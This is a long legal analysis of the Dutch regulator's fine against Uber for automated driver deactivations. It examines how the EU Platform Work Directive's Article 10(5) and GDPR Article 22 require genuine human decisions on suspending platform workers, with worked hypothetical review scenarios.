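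The two authorities emphasised different parts of Article 22. The Garante concentrated on the safeguards that must accompany an automated decision, most of which help a rider or driver get an account back after it has been blocked. The AP applied the prohibition itself and held that software should not have made these decisions alone, an approach meant to prevent automatic blocks. The Foodinho fine does not show how large a penalty for automated deactivation alone would be, because that decision also covered much else, including the tracking of riders' location outside working hours.

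### How the AP set the fine

The GDPR's cap of 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover is based on the financial year before the fine. The AP therefore used Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, although the violations had ended by 2022. That put the maximum at roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was about 1.85 per cent of turnover, or 46 per cent of the maximum, by PPC Land's calculation.

The AP said that all European privacy regulators calculate fines in the same way. Under their shared guidelines, a regulator starts from the type and seriousness of the breach and the size of the company. It then raises or lowers the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, how much harm they suffered and whether the company had broken the rules before. Finally, it checks that the fine is under the cap and is effective, proportionate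 and dissuasive.

The AP has not made public how it weighed these factors against each other. According to PPC Land, the published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information. If a court upheld only one of the two findings, nobody outside the case could predict how much of the €825 million Uber would still have to pay.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate mainly on the grounds that few drivers were affected. It told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year of a period that began in 2018, and it leaves out drivers whom the software blocked temporarily for ratings or suspected fraud. If the 126 were the only people harmed, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver, which would be hard to defend. The AP has not published its own count, so neither Uber's claim nor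 the size of the fine can be judged properly against the number of drivers affected.

### Uber's answer and its appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). A spokesperson said its approach included human reviews, "robust safeguards" and the opportunity to appeal. Paganini notes that Uber's appeal will have to establish whether these protections existed during the period the fine covers or were added later.

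Reports of Uber's account of what changed seem to conflict. According to DutchNews, Uber said that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. The difference may come from DutchNews's paraphrase, but it matters because Uber and the regulator disagree about whether the company automated these decisions.

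Uber's assurance also covers only permanent deactivation. The AP condemned temporary blocks too, and it accepts that Uber has stopped all the violations, so Uber must have changed how it handles temporary blocks or stopped using them. Neither side has explained publicly whether an employee now decides before a driver loses access or only soon afterwards. This matters because the directive requires a human to decide on suspensions as well as closures.

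Vimal reported on 24 August that Uber had filed its appeal. The European Data Protection Board confirmed this on 8 October and said that no court had given a final ruling. Dutch data protection law suspends a fine while an objection or appeal is pending, so Uber does not have to pay yet.

Large GDPR fines are often reduced or annulled at this stage. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, fines worth close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion announced under the regulation had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged. A Luxembourg court, for example, sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator. Uber could win a reduction if the judges found the amount excessive, even if it did not disprove that its software acted alone.

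The fine, if upheld, will go to the Dutch state, so drivers who lost income must claim compensation separately. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action against Uber to seek that compensation.

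## Which decisions must be taken by a human being?

Under the European Union directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". This rule is harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR.

The rule clearly covers permanently closing an account. It is less clear whether it covers a ten-minute lockout or a drop in the number of jobs that software offers a courier.

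### From human review to human decision

The European Commission's original proposal of December 2021 would have let software suspend a driver, who could then ask for a person to review the case. The European Parliament and the Council, which had to agree on the final text, added the requirement that a human take the initial decision. The right to a review remains in Article 11.

Recital 48, a numbered paragraph in the preamble, explains the addition. The GDPR already guarantees human intervention after an automated decision, but because losing an account or contract has such a serious impact, the recital calls for a human "always" to take these decisions. A platform that blocks accounts automatically and offers a prompt review is therefore following the model of the 2021 proposal, which the legislators did not think sufficient.

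The rest of Article 10 is less strict. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and employ people with the authority to override automated decisions. This authority implies that the directive allows some automated decisions. Software may therefore still assign jobs and set prices under human oversight, but a human must make decisions about accounts and contracts.

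### What counts as a decision

Article 10(5) applies to "any" decision of the listed kinds, whatever the platform's reason and however simple its software. Unlike the duty to give written reasons in Article 11, it is not limited to decisions that an automated decision-making system took or supported. A human must therefore decide before an account is locked, whether the platform uses an elaborate fraud model or a program that compares today's date with the expiry date of a licence.

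Locking an account automatically still involves a decision, even if the driver accepted the rule behind the lock in the contract, because the software has to apply that rule to a particular driver and can get the facts wrong. A manager's earlier choice of threshold should not count as the human decision. A person sets the threshold in every automated system, so if that were enough, every automatic block would count as a human decision and Article 10(5) would have no effect.

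The rule probably doesn't cover a refusal to open an account, because an applicant has no account to restrict. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems also lists recruitment separately from decisions about accounts. An applicant rejected by software may still have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. A human should, however, take any decision not to lift a temporary block, because it prolongs a suspension.

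The rule protects both the contract and the account. A human must make any decision to block a courier's account, even if the contract formally continues, and any decision to end a contract, even if the worker can still open the app.

The same wording helps drivers who work through a fleet company and have no contract with the platform, because the platform can still block their accounts. According to the preamble, a platform's obligations stay the same when an outside provider runs its software.

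### How broad is a restriction?

Under Recital 46 of the EU text, any limit on working through the account counts as a restriction, including a limit on access "to work assignments". The recital sets no minimum length, so even a one-hour block counts.

The legislators almost certainly did not want an employee to approve every match between a driver and a trip. Read literally, though, the mention of work assignments would cover almost everything that a platform's software does, because offering a trip to one driver means not offering it to another. The directive lists access to work assignments separately from the restriction of accounts when it defines automated decision-making systems, and it regulates such systems mainly through transparency and oversight.

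A more workable reading starts from the recital's reference to a limit "imposed" on the person. On this reading, a platform imposes a limit when it singles somebody out, for example by barring a courier from evening shifts after a complaint, but not when it gives an order to another courier because that courier is closer to the restaurant. A court might draw the line elsewhere. Courts use a directive's preamble to interpret it, but the preamble does not bind them as the articles do.

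### What is "equivalent detriment"?

The directive gives no examples of other decisions that are as harmful as a restriction, suspension or termination, but Articles 9 and 11 give some indication of what they might be. Article 9 requires platforms to tell people in advance the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing accounts, refusing to pay for work, or changing someone's contractual status. Article 11 requires platforms to give written reasons for the same kinds of decision.

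Article 10(5) does not mention refusal of payment. The legislators included it in the articles before and after, so the omission looks deliberate. A platform can therefore probably let software refuse payment for a single disputed trip, provided the platform gives its reasons in writing and complies with the GDPR. Withholding several weeks of earnings could be different, because the worker's loss would be similar to that from a suspension.

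Workers and platforms are likely to disagree about how much harm is enough to require a human decision. A courier's lawyer can argue that the threshold is low because the list begins with restrictions, which recital 46 defines as any limit at all, so even a modest loss of work is "equivalent" to something on the list. A platform can answer that the threshold is higher because recital 48 justifies the rule by the serious impact of these decisions.

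The platform's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but it cannot mean that only a complete loss of work counts. Otherwise a platform could cut a courier's orders by 90 per cent, leave the account open and never involve a human. A sensible comparison would consider how much work the person lost and for how long, which the platform's records of job offers and earnings would usually show.

### How the rule differs from Article 22

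The two provisions overlap when software alone closes a driver's account, but each also covers situations that the other does not.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 10(5) of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Anyone whose data a company processes | Persons performing platform work, employed or self-employed |
| Decisions covered | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Restriction, suspension or termination of an account or contract, and decisions of equivalent detriment |
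| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | None |
| When a human must act | Before the decision or, if an exception applies, possibly only after a complaint | When the platform takes the decision |
| Does the person have to object first? | No, on the AP's reading | No |

Because the rule has no exceptions, a platform cannot have drivers agree to automatic suspension through a contract clause or a tick box. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a member state could pass a law that allows automated fraud checks with suitable safeguards. If that law let software suspend platform workers' accounts, it would satisfy the GDPR but conflict with the directive.

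Article 10(5) also avoids the dispute between the Amsterdam District Court and the AP over whether a short block is significant, because a driver only has to show that the platform suspended or restricted the account. The significance of the harm matters only for measures not on the list.

Article 10(5) requires the platform to have a human make the decision, whereas Article 22 is worded as a right of the individual. Article 10(5) therefore also protects a driver who does not know that software was involved.

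Article 22 is still broader in other respects. It can apply to automated decisions about pay or trip allocation that significantly affect a driver but are less harmful than a suspension.

### Does the rule allow a provisional automatic block?

Suppose software finds at two in the morning that a driver's trips match a known pattern of fraud. The platform might want to block the driver immediately, as Uber used to, and have an employee confirm or lift the block soon afterwards.

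Article 10(5) does not allow an automated system to impose a provisional block, because even a short block is a suspension and the article contains no exception for urgent cases. The legislators wrote exceptions into the directive where they wanted them. For instance, the presumption of employment does not apply in tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless national law extends it to them.

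Platforms still have serious reasons for wanting instant blocks. A driver who is faking trips can fake more while the case waits for review. A thief with a courier's password may be able to change the bank details and take the courier's earnings. If a stranger is using a driver's account, the next passenger may get into a car with someone the platform has never vetted. Software can react within seconds at any hour, but a small platform may have nobody on duty at night.

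A platform could use these risks to argue that locking an account for a few minutes is preparation for a decision, and that the suspension begins only when an employee confirms it. It could ask a court to interpret the human-decision rule in light of the freedom to conduct a business, which the directive's preamble mentions and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises.

This argument is weak because the driver cannot work during the lock, whatever the platform calls it. A court that accepted five minutes would have to explain why thirty minutes or a weekend was too long, and the directive offers no basis for choosing a limit. Platforms would have an incentive to stretch any limit the court set. The AP found Uber's temporary fraud blocks unlawful even under the less strict rule in Article 22.

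A human can also decide quickly, which reduces the need for an exception. Article 10(5) does not require the platform to finish its investigation or hear the driver before suspending the account. An employee can look at the evidence, decide that the risk justifies a provisional suspension, and investigate afterwards. Software can do everything before that decision, including collecting the evidence and moving the most dangerous cases to the front of the queue. A large company can afford to have staff on duty at all hours.

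In many fraud cases, the platform also loses little by waiting briefly, even if the suspicion turns out to be right. It usually handles the passenger's payment, so it can hold back the disputed fare while an employee looks at the file and the driver stays online.

Immediate physical danger is a stronger case for an exception. If an employee cannot respond before a passenger gets into the car, a court may be reluctant to penalise the platform for letting its software act. Even then, the software could cancel that one trip and leave the account open until someone has checked. There is some doubt about this too, because Recital 46 mentions access to work assignments, but cancelling one trip is much easier to defend than locking a driver out.

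An employee who must process hundreds of alerts an hour may approve them all without reading them. How carefully the employee must review each alert is a separate legal question, but a platform that relies on very fast decisions will find it harder to show that a person actually made them.

### Failed selfie checks

A selfie check works somewhat like a password, and nobody expects an employee to reject each wrong password. Asking every driver for a photograph before a shift does not single anyone out. If the photograph does not match the one on file, the software can ask for another.

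The human-decision rule becomes relevant when identity-check software goes beyond requesting a photograph and locks the driver's account. The platform is then treating the driver as an impostor or as someone who has rented out the account, but the driver may only have grown a beard or taken the picture in a dark car. An employee can often see this at once by comparing the two photographs. The directive calls for reliable identity checks, but it does not exempt them from Article 10(5).

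Platforms can fairly object that a failed identity check may mean a stranger is driving. They could reduce the risk by running the check before the driver goes online, when no passenger is waiting, and by having someone available to review failures. The software would then have to leave the driver's access open until that person decided, unless a court accepted that a driver who has not yet proved their identity has not yet logged in. That interpretation is plausible for a check that takes a minute or two, but becomes less so the longer the driver has to wait.

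### Expired licences

A human seems to add least when a licence has expired. The driver can no longer legally carry passengers, the expiry date is on record, and the employee has no discretion, so requiring a person to make the decision can look like a formality.

A platform's record that a driver's licence has expired may be wrong. The driver may have uploaded a new licence that nobody has processed, or the software may have misread the date on a scanned document. A person can find either error by opening the file. Article 10(5) contains no exception for decisions that leave no room for judgment, so automatically locking the account on the expiry date would breach it.

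Compliance should be easy here because the platform knows in advance when each driver's licence will expire. It can remind the driver several weeks before, and on the last day an employee can look at the drivers who have not renewed and decide which accounts to suspend. That would be a decision about each driver, unlike a general instruction to lock the account of every driver whose licence expires.

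A licensing law may also forbid the platform to send passengers to an unlicensed driver. This conflicts with the duty to have a human decide only if nobody is available to make that decision when the licence expires, and the platform can prevent that by planning ahead.

### Log-outs after declined trips

Some apps may log a driver out after several declined or unanswered trip requests. If the driver can go back online with one tap, the log-out barely limits the ability to work. It may only be meant to check that the driver is still there, so that passengers don't wait for someone who is away. Recital 46 refers to "any limitation", so read very literally, this could still count as a restriction, but a court would probably expect a real obstacle to working.

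If the app forces a driver to take a half-hour break for declining trips, the platform has suspended the account for half an hour. The penalty's purpose also matters to the driver, because it makes refusing unprofitable work costly. To keep such penalties, a platform would need a person to impose each one, which would probably make very short ones too expensive to be worthwhile.

### Lower rankings and fewer jobs

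On platforms for cleaning or care work, customers may choose from a ranked list of profiles. A cleaner who drops from third to eighth place is less visible, but customers can still find and book them. Rankings change constantly with ratings and availability, and a small drop is not a restriction of the account and does less harm than one.

Removing a cleaner's profile from the search results is a restriction, because new customers can no longer book the cleaner through the platform. Dropping the profile to hundredth place may have nearly the same effect, leaving the cleaner with a fully functional account but no work. The term "equivalent detriment" is useful for cases like this.

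A fall in the number of jobs offered to a driver or courier raises the same issue but is harder to detect. The worker sees fewer requests but cannot tell whether demand has fallen, more drivers have come online or the software has changed how it assesses that person.

It can also be difficult to identify a decision. A fall in offers may result from thousands of separate matches, none of which harmed the driver much. The preamble gives people a right to an explanation of "a set of decisions", but Article 10(5) uses only the singular. If the software lowered the driver's score and the lower score led to fewer offers, that change in the score is the natural decision to examine. Ola's fraud probability score is a possible example.

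The reason for the fall in orders should also matter. If software sends a courier fewer orders because it has flagged them for possible fraud, that is a sanction, and a human should take the decision if the loss is substantial. There is no sanction if orders fall because the courier has moved to a quieter district. Systems that favour couriers with high acceptance rates are between these two cases, because they apply the same formula to everyone but may leave some people with almost no work. The wording of Article 10(5) supports a claim by those people, though it would be harder to win than a claim by someone whose account had been blocked.

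### What national laws can change

Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania have already implemented the directive, so their courts will start from the national wording of the rule. If that wording is vaguer than Article 10(5), the courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

Article 10(5) does not let states add an exception for urgent cases, contracts or consent. A national law could define the rule's terms more precisely, for example by specifying that a forced log-out counts as a suspension, or how large a fall in offered work counts as equivalent detriment. For people with an employment relationship, the directive sets only minimum rights, so a state could also require a human to decide on refusals of payment.

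National courts may decide the hard cases differently until the Court of Justice of the European Union rules on them. A platform that operates across the EU would take a risk by designing its procedure around the most permissive reading of the rule.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would loosen Article 22 of the GDPR but keep its three exceptions. It would replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a provision that allows such decisions only on one of those three grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This change alone may have little effect, because automated decisions outside the three grounds would remain unlawful. The new wording might even make it clearer that a driver does not have to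 object first.

The change to the contract exception is more important. The exception would no longer depend on whether a human could have taken the decision. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past cases, including the Uber deactivation case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports their conclusion that Uber would have been in a stronger position. The company could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers.

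That seems right, although Uber might still have lost. It would have had to show that automation was necessary in some sense, and to give drivers the minimum safeguards.

Member states have been less willing than the Commission to rewrite the article. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also seems to return to a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble kept the point that matters most for platforms, which is that a company would not be barred from leaving a decision to software just because a human could make it. Negotiations continued after June, so the Council's final position may differ.

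The member states' ambassadors agreed that position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a failed attempt (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations can start only when the Parliament has adopted its own position, and the proposal has attracted more than 1,000 amendments there. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but that is very unlikely because the Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

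The Omnibus would not amend the Platform Work Directive. Even if a looser Article 22 of the GDPR allowed a platform to suspend an account automatically, the suspension would still breach the national law implementing Article 10(5) of the directive.

The change would have more effect on decisions outside that rule, such as how software sets pay or distributes ordinary trips. It could also hurt drivers in countries that are late in implementing the directive. If the Omnibus took effect before those countries' laws did, drivers there would have to challenge an automatic block under the weakened Article 22 and could not enforce the human-decision rule against the platform.

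## How much must the human do for the decision to count as human?

Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take the decision but does not specify what that person must read, know or be free to do. It also does not contain the word "meaningful", which lawyers use for the standard under the GDPR. So a platform might think it complies if an employee presses a button to approve every suspension its software proposes.

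EU legislators did set standards for two other groups of staff. Under Article 10(2), the people who oversee automated systems and evaluate their effects must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. Under Article 11(1), the contact persons who discuss decisions with workers must also have the competence, training and authority for their role. Neither provision expressly covers the employee who decides to close an account.

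### Is one click enough?

The literal reading relies on that omission. The legislators required competence, training and authority shortly before Article 10(5) and again shortly after it, so they could easily have required them in Article 10(5) too. A platform can add that, because it risks very large fines, it should be able to tell from the text what it has to do. On this reading, a suspension counts as a human decision even if the employee confirms 500 an hour without opening a file.

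If one click counted as a human decision, the rule would achieve very little. Drivers would still lose their accounts because of a software flag, just slightly later. Article 22 of the GDPR would also offer some protection. But if the platform could bring its fraud checks within the contract exception, that protection would apply only after the block, and one click would be enough under both laws until then.

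A good textual argument supports a stronger standard. Taking a decision means choosing between outcomes, and someone who confirms whatever appears on the screen has not chosen anything. This may also explain why Article 10(5) does not mention authority. An overseer needs an express power to override because the software has already decided, but a person who takes the decision must already have the power to decide otherwise. The argument is a weaker explanation of why the article does not mention training.

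Recital 48 also supports the stronger standard, because it presents the human-decision rule as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards. An additional safeguard that required less of the human than the GDPR does would make little sense. The preamble also describes the directive's rules on automated decisions as more specific than the GDPR's, and states that the directive's data protection terms should be understood in light of the GDPR's definitions. The GDPR does not define a human decision, so this doesn't settle the matter. But it would be strange if a click that was only a token gesture under the GDPR counted as a genuine decision under the directive.

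A court will probably adopt the stronger reading, though it might not apply every detail of the GDPR guidance. National legislatures could remove the doubt by requiring the person who decides to have competence, training and authority. If they simply copy Article 10(5), they leave the question to the courts.

### What the data protection authorities require

The usual starting point under the GDPR is WP251, guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted before the regulation took effect. Under WP251, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a passage that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation version of its own guidance. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated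 decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), takes the same position and adds that the person must participate actively.

WP251 gives the example of software that in effect produces a recommendation. If a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated. It is solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's results without influencing the outcome. The "other factors" matter for platforms because a reviewer who sees only the data the software used can repeat its calculation but has little basis for disagreeing with the result.

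The guidelines also tell companies to record how much a human does, and at what stage, in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of using people's data. Under Article 8 of the directive, platforms must consult the people who work through them, and their representatives, when assessing their automated systems, and must give the completed assessment to workers' representatives. If the platform has described the process honestly, a union could learn before any driver goes to court that, for example, reviewers have 30 seconds per file.

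WP251 does not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal used guidelines from the European authorities when it interpreted the right of access in 2023. A court deciding what Article 10(5) requires of a reviewer could do the same.

### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its business partners made the decisions.

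The German court hearing the case saw that OQ might be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one if it had not taken the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank formally made the decision. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which supports the AP's view that drivers do not have to object first.

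A driver could make the same argument about a fraud score. If a platform's reviewers close nearly every account with a high score, the score has arguably determined the outcome before they open the file. A Dutch parliamentary paper interprets the judgment similarly, concluding that Article 22 applies if the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human takes the final decision.

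But frequent agreement with a score does not prove that reviewers depend on it. If a fraud detection program is right 98 times out of 100, careful reviewers who examine every file from scratch will agree with it about 98 times. A platform with that rate of agreement would need other evidence that its reviewers reached their own conclusions. SCHUFA also involved two companies, and the German court worried about a gap between their responsibilities. When one platform runs both the software and the review team, a court may simply ask whether the team had any real influence.

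A driver could try to extend SCHUFA to the directive by arguing that if the score was the real decision, no human being took it. The platform could reply that Article 10(5) covers restrictions, suspensions and terminations, and that a score is none of these. That is true, but the platform would still have to show that the employee who followed the score made a decision.

The CJEU ruled on automated decisions again on 27 February 2025. The AP cites that judgment in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory document for the Dutch tax authority, on what information people can demand about the logic of a decision. It cites its own guidance, not the judgment, on what a human reviewer must do.

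### The AP's guidance on meaningful human intervention

The AP published the final version of that guidance in July 2025. The AP warned in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the human role must not be merely symbolic. The consultation version covers the reviewers, the design of the technology, the working process and the organisation's responsibility for the result. The AP did not intend it as a checklist, because the importance of each question depends on the decision.

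The AP applies the guidance in the document for the tax authority. The tax authority had more than 100 tools for selecting cases that needed closer attention, and reported that a human was involved in over three quarters of them. The AP told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful. The AP considers involvement meaningful if the human's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences.

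The AP expects three things of the employee:

- They have all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
- They are competent to take the decision and understand, at least in outline, how the software reached its result.
- They can go against the software, do so when necessary, and don't accept its results too readily.

The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or a confusing system undermines an otherwise adequate review. It also mentions an Austrian administrative court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

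Software can still choose which files a person examines. The AP set out its conditions for the tax authority in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The AP does not normally regard the inconvenience of a light check as significant, but it is stricter if the organisation keeps or shares profiles of flagged people for other purposes.

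By the same logic, a platform may use a fraud flag to queue a driver's file for review. But if the flag also sharply reduced the driver's trip offers, the harm would begin before anyone had reviewed the case.

### How to tell whether a human really decided

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) helps those institutions assess their own procedures. The checklist is not a formal compliance test, but together with WP251 and the AP's guidance, it suggests what a court or regulator could look for at a platform.

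**Time per file** is the easiest thing to measure. An employee who handles 600 files in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. That may be enough to compare an expired licence with a newly uploaded one, but not to find out why a driver took 11 detours. The AP sets no minimum time because the time needed depends on the decision. It asks how many files reviewers handle each day and whether they have targets to meet. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift.

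**Access to the evidence** includes an explanation of what produced the flag, because a reviewer learns little from a risk score of 0.5 alone. The order and presentation of the information also matter, because a red warning or the label "potential fraudster" can influence the reviewer before they look at anything else.

In the AP's example, a delivery service's software uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. An employee then judges whether the complaint is specific and serious, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the delivery person. A reviewer deciding whether to close an account for low ratings would similarly need to see the individual ratings and comments as well as the average.

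**The power to depart from the flag** must exist in practice as well as on paper. Advisers in Polish employment offices could correct the category an algorithm gave a jobseeker, but the system recorded every change and, according to the AP, they rarely made changes because they feared punishment. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, also mentions excessive workloads and unclear guidelines. A platform could similarly discourage its reviewers by paying them for speed or questioning only those who reject flags. Its screen could also let them only close the account or leave it open, when a warning would be fairer.

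Article 10(2) of the directive protects overseers from dismissal, but it does not expressly protect a reviewer who rejects more of the software's flags than the company would like. The reviewer could argue that checking the software's recommendations is a form of oversight. That is a reasonable argument, since Article 10(2) covers oversight of decisions that software merely supports, but a platform could reply that deciding on accounts is a different job.

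**Hearing the worker** is not always compulsory under the GDPR guidance. The AP says that contacting the person about missing or unusual information may sometimes be necessary, but warns that such requests can be a burden. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave considerable weight to contact with the worker when it found that Uber had not shown that its risk team's reviews were more than symbolic.

In a fraud case that depends on what the driver intended, a reviewer can hardly claim to have all the relevant data without asking the driver. The conversation can follow an urgent suspension, but it should come before the platform closes the account permanently. It must also be able to change the result, which it can't do if company policy requires closure above a certain score.

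The overturn rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, is useful only alongside an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If 10 per cent of flags are mistaken, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those mistakes without rejecting any correct flags, they will overturn 8 per cent of all flags. If they overturn only 0.1 per cent, they are catching one mistake in a hundred. But if only 0.1 per cent of flags are mistaken, the same overturn rate could mean that reviewers catch every mistake.

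In its final guidance, the AP recommends that organisations monitor override rates, among other measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The AP treats these rates as a starting point for further investigation. It suggests occasionally giving reviewers deliberately misleading results to see whether they notice, and having them decide some cases without the software. A platform could also check how many accounts it reopens after complaints. If it reopens many but its reviewers almost never reject a flag, the reviewers are probably missing mistakes that drivers later point out.

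A high overturn rate does not guarantee a good process either. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly. Reviewers who reject half the flags may be doing their job well, but the software still exposes many innocent drivers to investigation.

Records make it possible to check how much the human did. The EDPS recommends logging every override, tracing decisions to their grounds and documenting how often reviewers disagree with one another. It also recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions. A second reviewer may adopt the first reviewer's conclusion if they see it before the evidence.

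Platforms should record the reasons for confirming a flag as carefully as the reasons for rejecting it, because otherwise confirming is easier. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so managers should also be careful how they use these records.

### Three reviewers and the same flag

Suppose a platform's software flags a driver for 11 detours in a month, all of which raised the fare, and recommends closing the account permanently. The account stays open while an employee reviews the case, and the platform could organise that review in three ways.

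| | Clicking through a queue | Investigating the case | Signing an AI-prepared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent by the employee | 20 seconds | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Evidence the employee sees | Score and recommendation | Trip records, maps and complaints | AI-written summary and draft decision |
| Contact with the driver | None | Telephone call | The AI system exchanges messages with the driver |
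| Power to reject the flag | On paper, almost never used | Yes, and used when necessary | Yes, but rarely used |
| Record | Time of the click | Notes and the employee's own reasons | Detailed reasons written by the AI system |

#### The reviewer who clicks

The employee who clicks through the queue satisfies Article 10(5) only if it is read literally. Under WP251 and the AP's guidance, the decision is still solely automated because the employee has no real influence on it. This would be true even if the job description allowed the employee to reject flags, because the employee can't properly check a flag in 20 seconds without trip records.

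Showing the employee the full file would help only if they had time to read it. The platform could slow the queue, but a longer interval between clicks would not prove that anyone had looked at the evidence. To defend the process, the platform would need to show that reviewers opened the trip records and noticed mistakes.

#### The reviewer who investigates

The second employee opens the trip records, sees that most of the detours were near the same bridge and calls the driver, who explains that the bridge was closed. The employee checks this and drops the case. This is a human decision under either reading of the directive.

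The decision would still count as human if the employee found that the bridge had been open, did not believe the driver and closed the account. A human decision can go against the worker, and it can be mistaken. It also does not matter that software selected the file, because nothing happened to the driver until the employee had assessed the case.

Some flags can be reviewed in less than 40 minutes. An employee might clear this driver in five minutes by looking at a map, and a simple document check could take less. The investigation counts because the employee looks for information that could change the outcome and is free to act on it.

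#### The reviewer who signs an AI-prepared file

In the third and hardest case, the AI system collects the trip records, asks the driver for an explanation, compares the answer with traffic data and drafts a decision with reasons. The employee then reads the draft and signs it. The investigation may be more thorough than many human reviewers could manage, but a human has done very little of it.

The platform can argue that managers have always signed decisions prepared by their staff. Article 10(5) requires a human to take the decision, but it does not require a human to collect the evidence or write the letter. The AP also accepts that an algorithm may provide the information for a decision that a person makes.

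But this system provides a conclusion as well as information. The AP considers human intervention less meaningful when the person only checks the algorithm's output, especially if it is unclear how the algorithm reached it, because the decision has in effect already been made. It accepts that a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be enough. The employee would therefore have to use the four minutes to examine the case itself as well as read the persuasive draft.

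The employee also depends on which evidence the AI system selects. If the driver wrote that the police had closed the bridge after an accident, and the AI system summarized this only as "blamed traffic", an employee who read just the summary would miss the explanation. To consider the driver's side properly, the employee must at least read the driver's own messages and be able to ask a follow-up question.

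Written reasons are weaker evidence of human review when an AI system drafts them than when an employee does. An employee who writes that the driver's explanation does not fit the traffic data has probably compared the two, but the same sentence written by an AI system is no evidence of what the employee did. A regulator would need other evidence, such as a log of the original records the employee opened or examples of drafts the employee changed or rejected.

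Under SCHUFA, a driver can also argue that the AI system's recommendation plays the determining role if employees sign almost every draft. The platform could answer by showing that employees found errors it had planted in the drafts as a test. Without such evidence, the signature should not count as a human decision under the stronger reading of Article 10(5).

The platform could improve the process without giving up the AI system. It could show the employee the trip records and the driver's messages first, and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the draft. The employee would then have their own view to compare with the recommendation. The AI system could still find the records, translate messages and point out contradictions. But the employee would need more than four minutes for a contested fraud case, so the platform would save less time.

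## Does putting a human in the decision change the outcome?

A human reviewer prevents a wrongful deactivation only by rejecting a mistaken flag from the software. People who use algorithms to make decisions catch some of the software's errors, miss others and add some of their own. Researchers have mostly studied this with judges, doctors and members of the public. The closest evidence on platforms comes from worker surveys and from two places that already regulate deactivation, Seattle and Australia.

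### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, 100 of a platform's 10,000 drivers commit fraud. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 honest drivers. Although that is only 2 per cent of honest drivers, they make up 69 per cent of the 288 drivers flagged, because honest drivers outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1.

The table shows what different reviewers would do with these flags, assuming that they confirm all 90 correct ones.

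| Review | Honest drivers removed | Honest drivers as a share of everyone removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 69% |
| Reviewer confirms 95% of wrong flags | About 188 | 68% |
| Reviewer clears 80% of wrong flags | About 40 | 31% |

The first reviewer saves only about ten honest drivers. The second saves about 158, but has to reject 55 per cent of all flags to do so. A manager who expects staff to agree with the software most of the time would think the second reviewer was doing a bad job.

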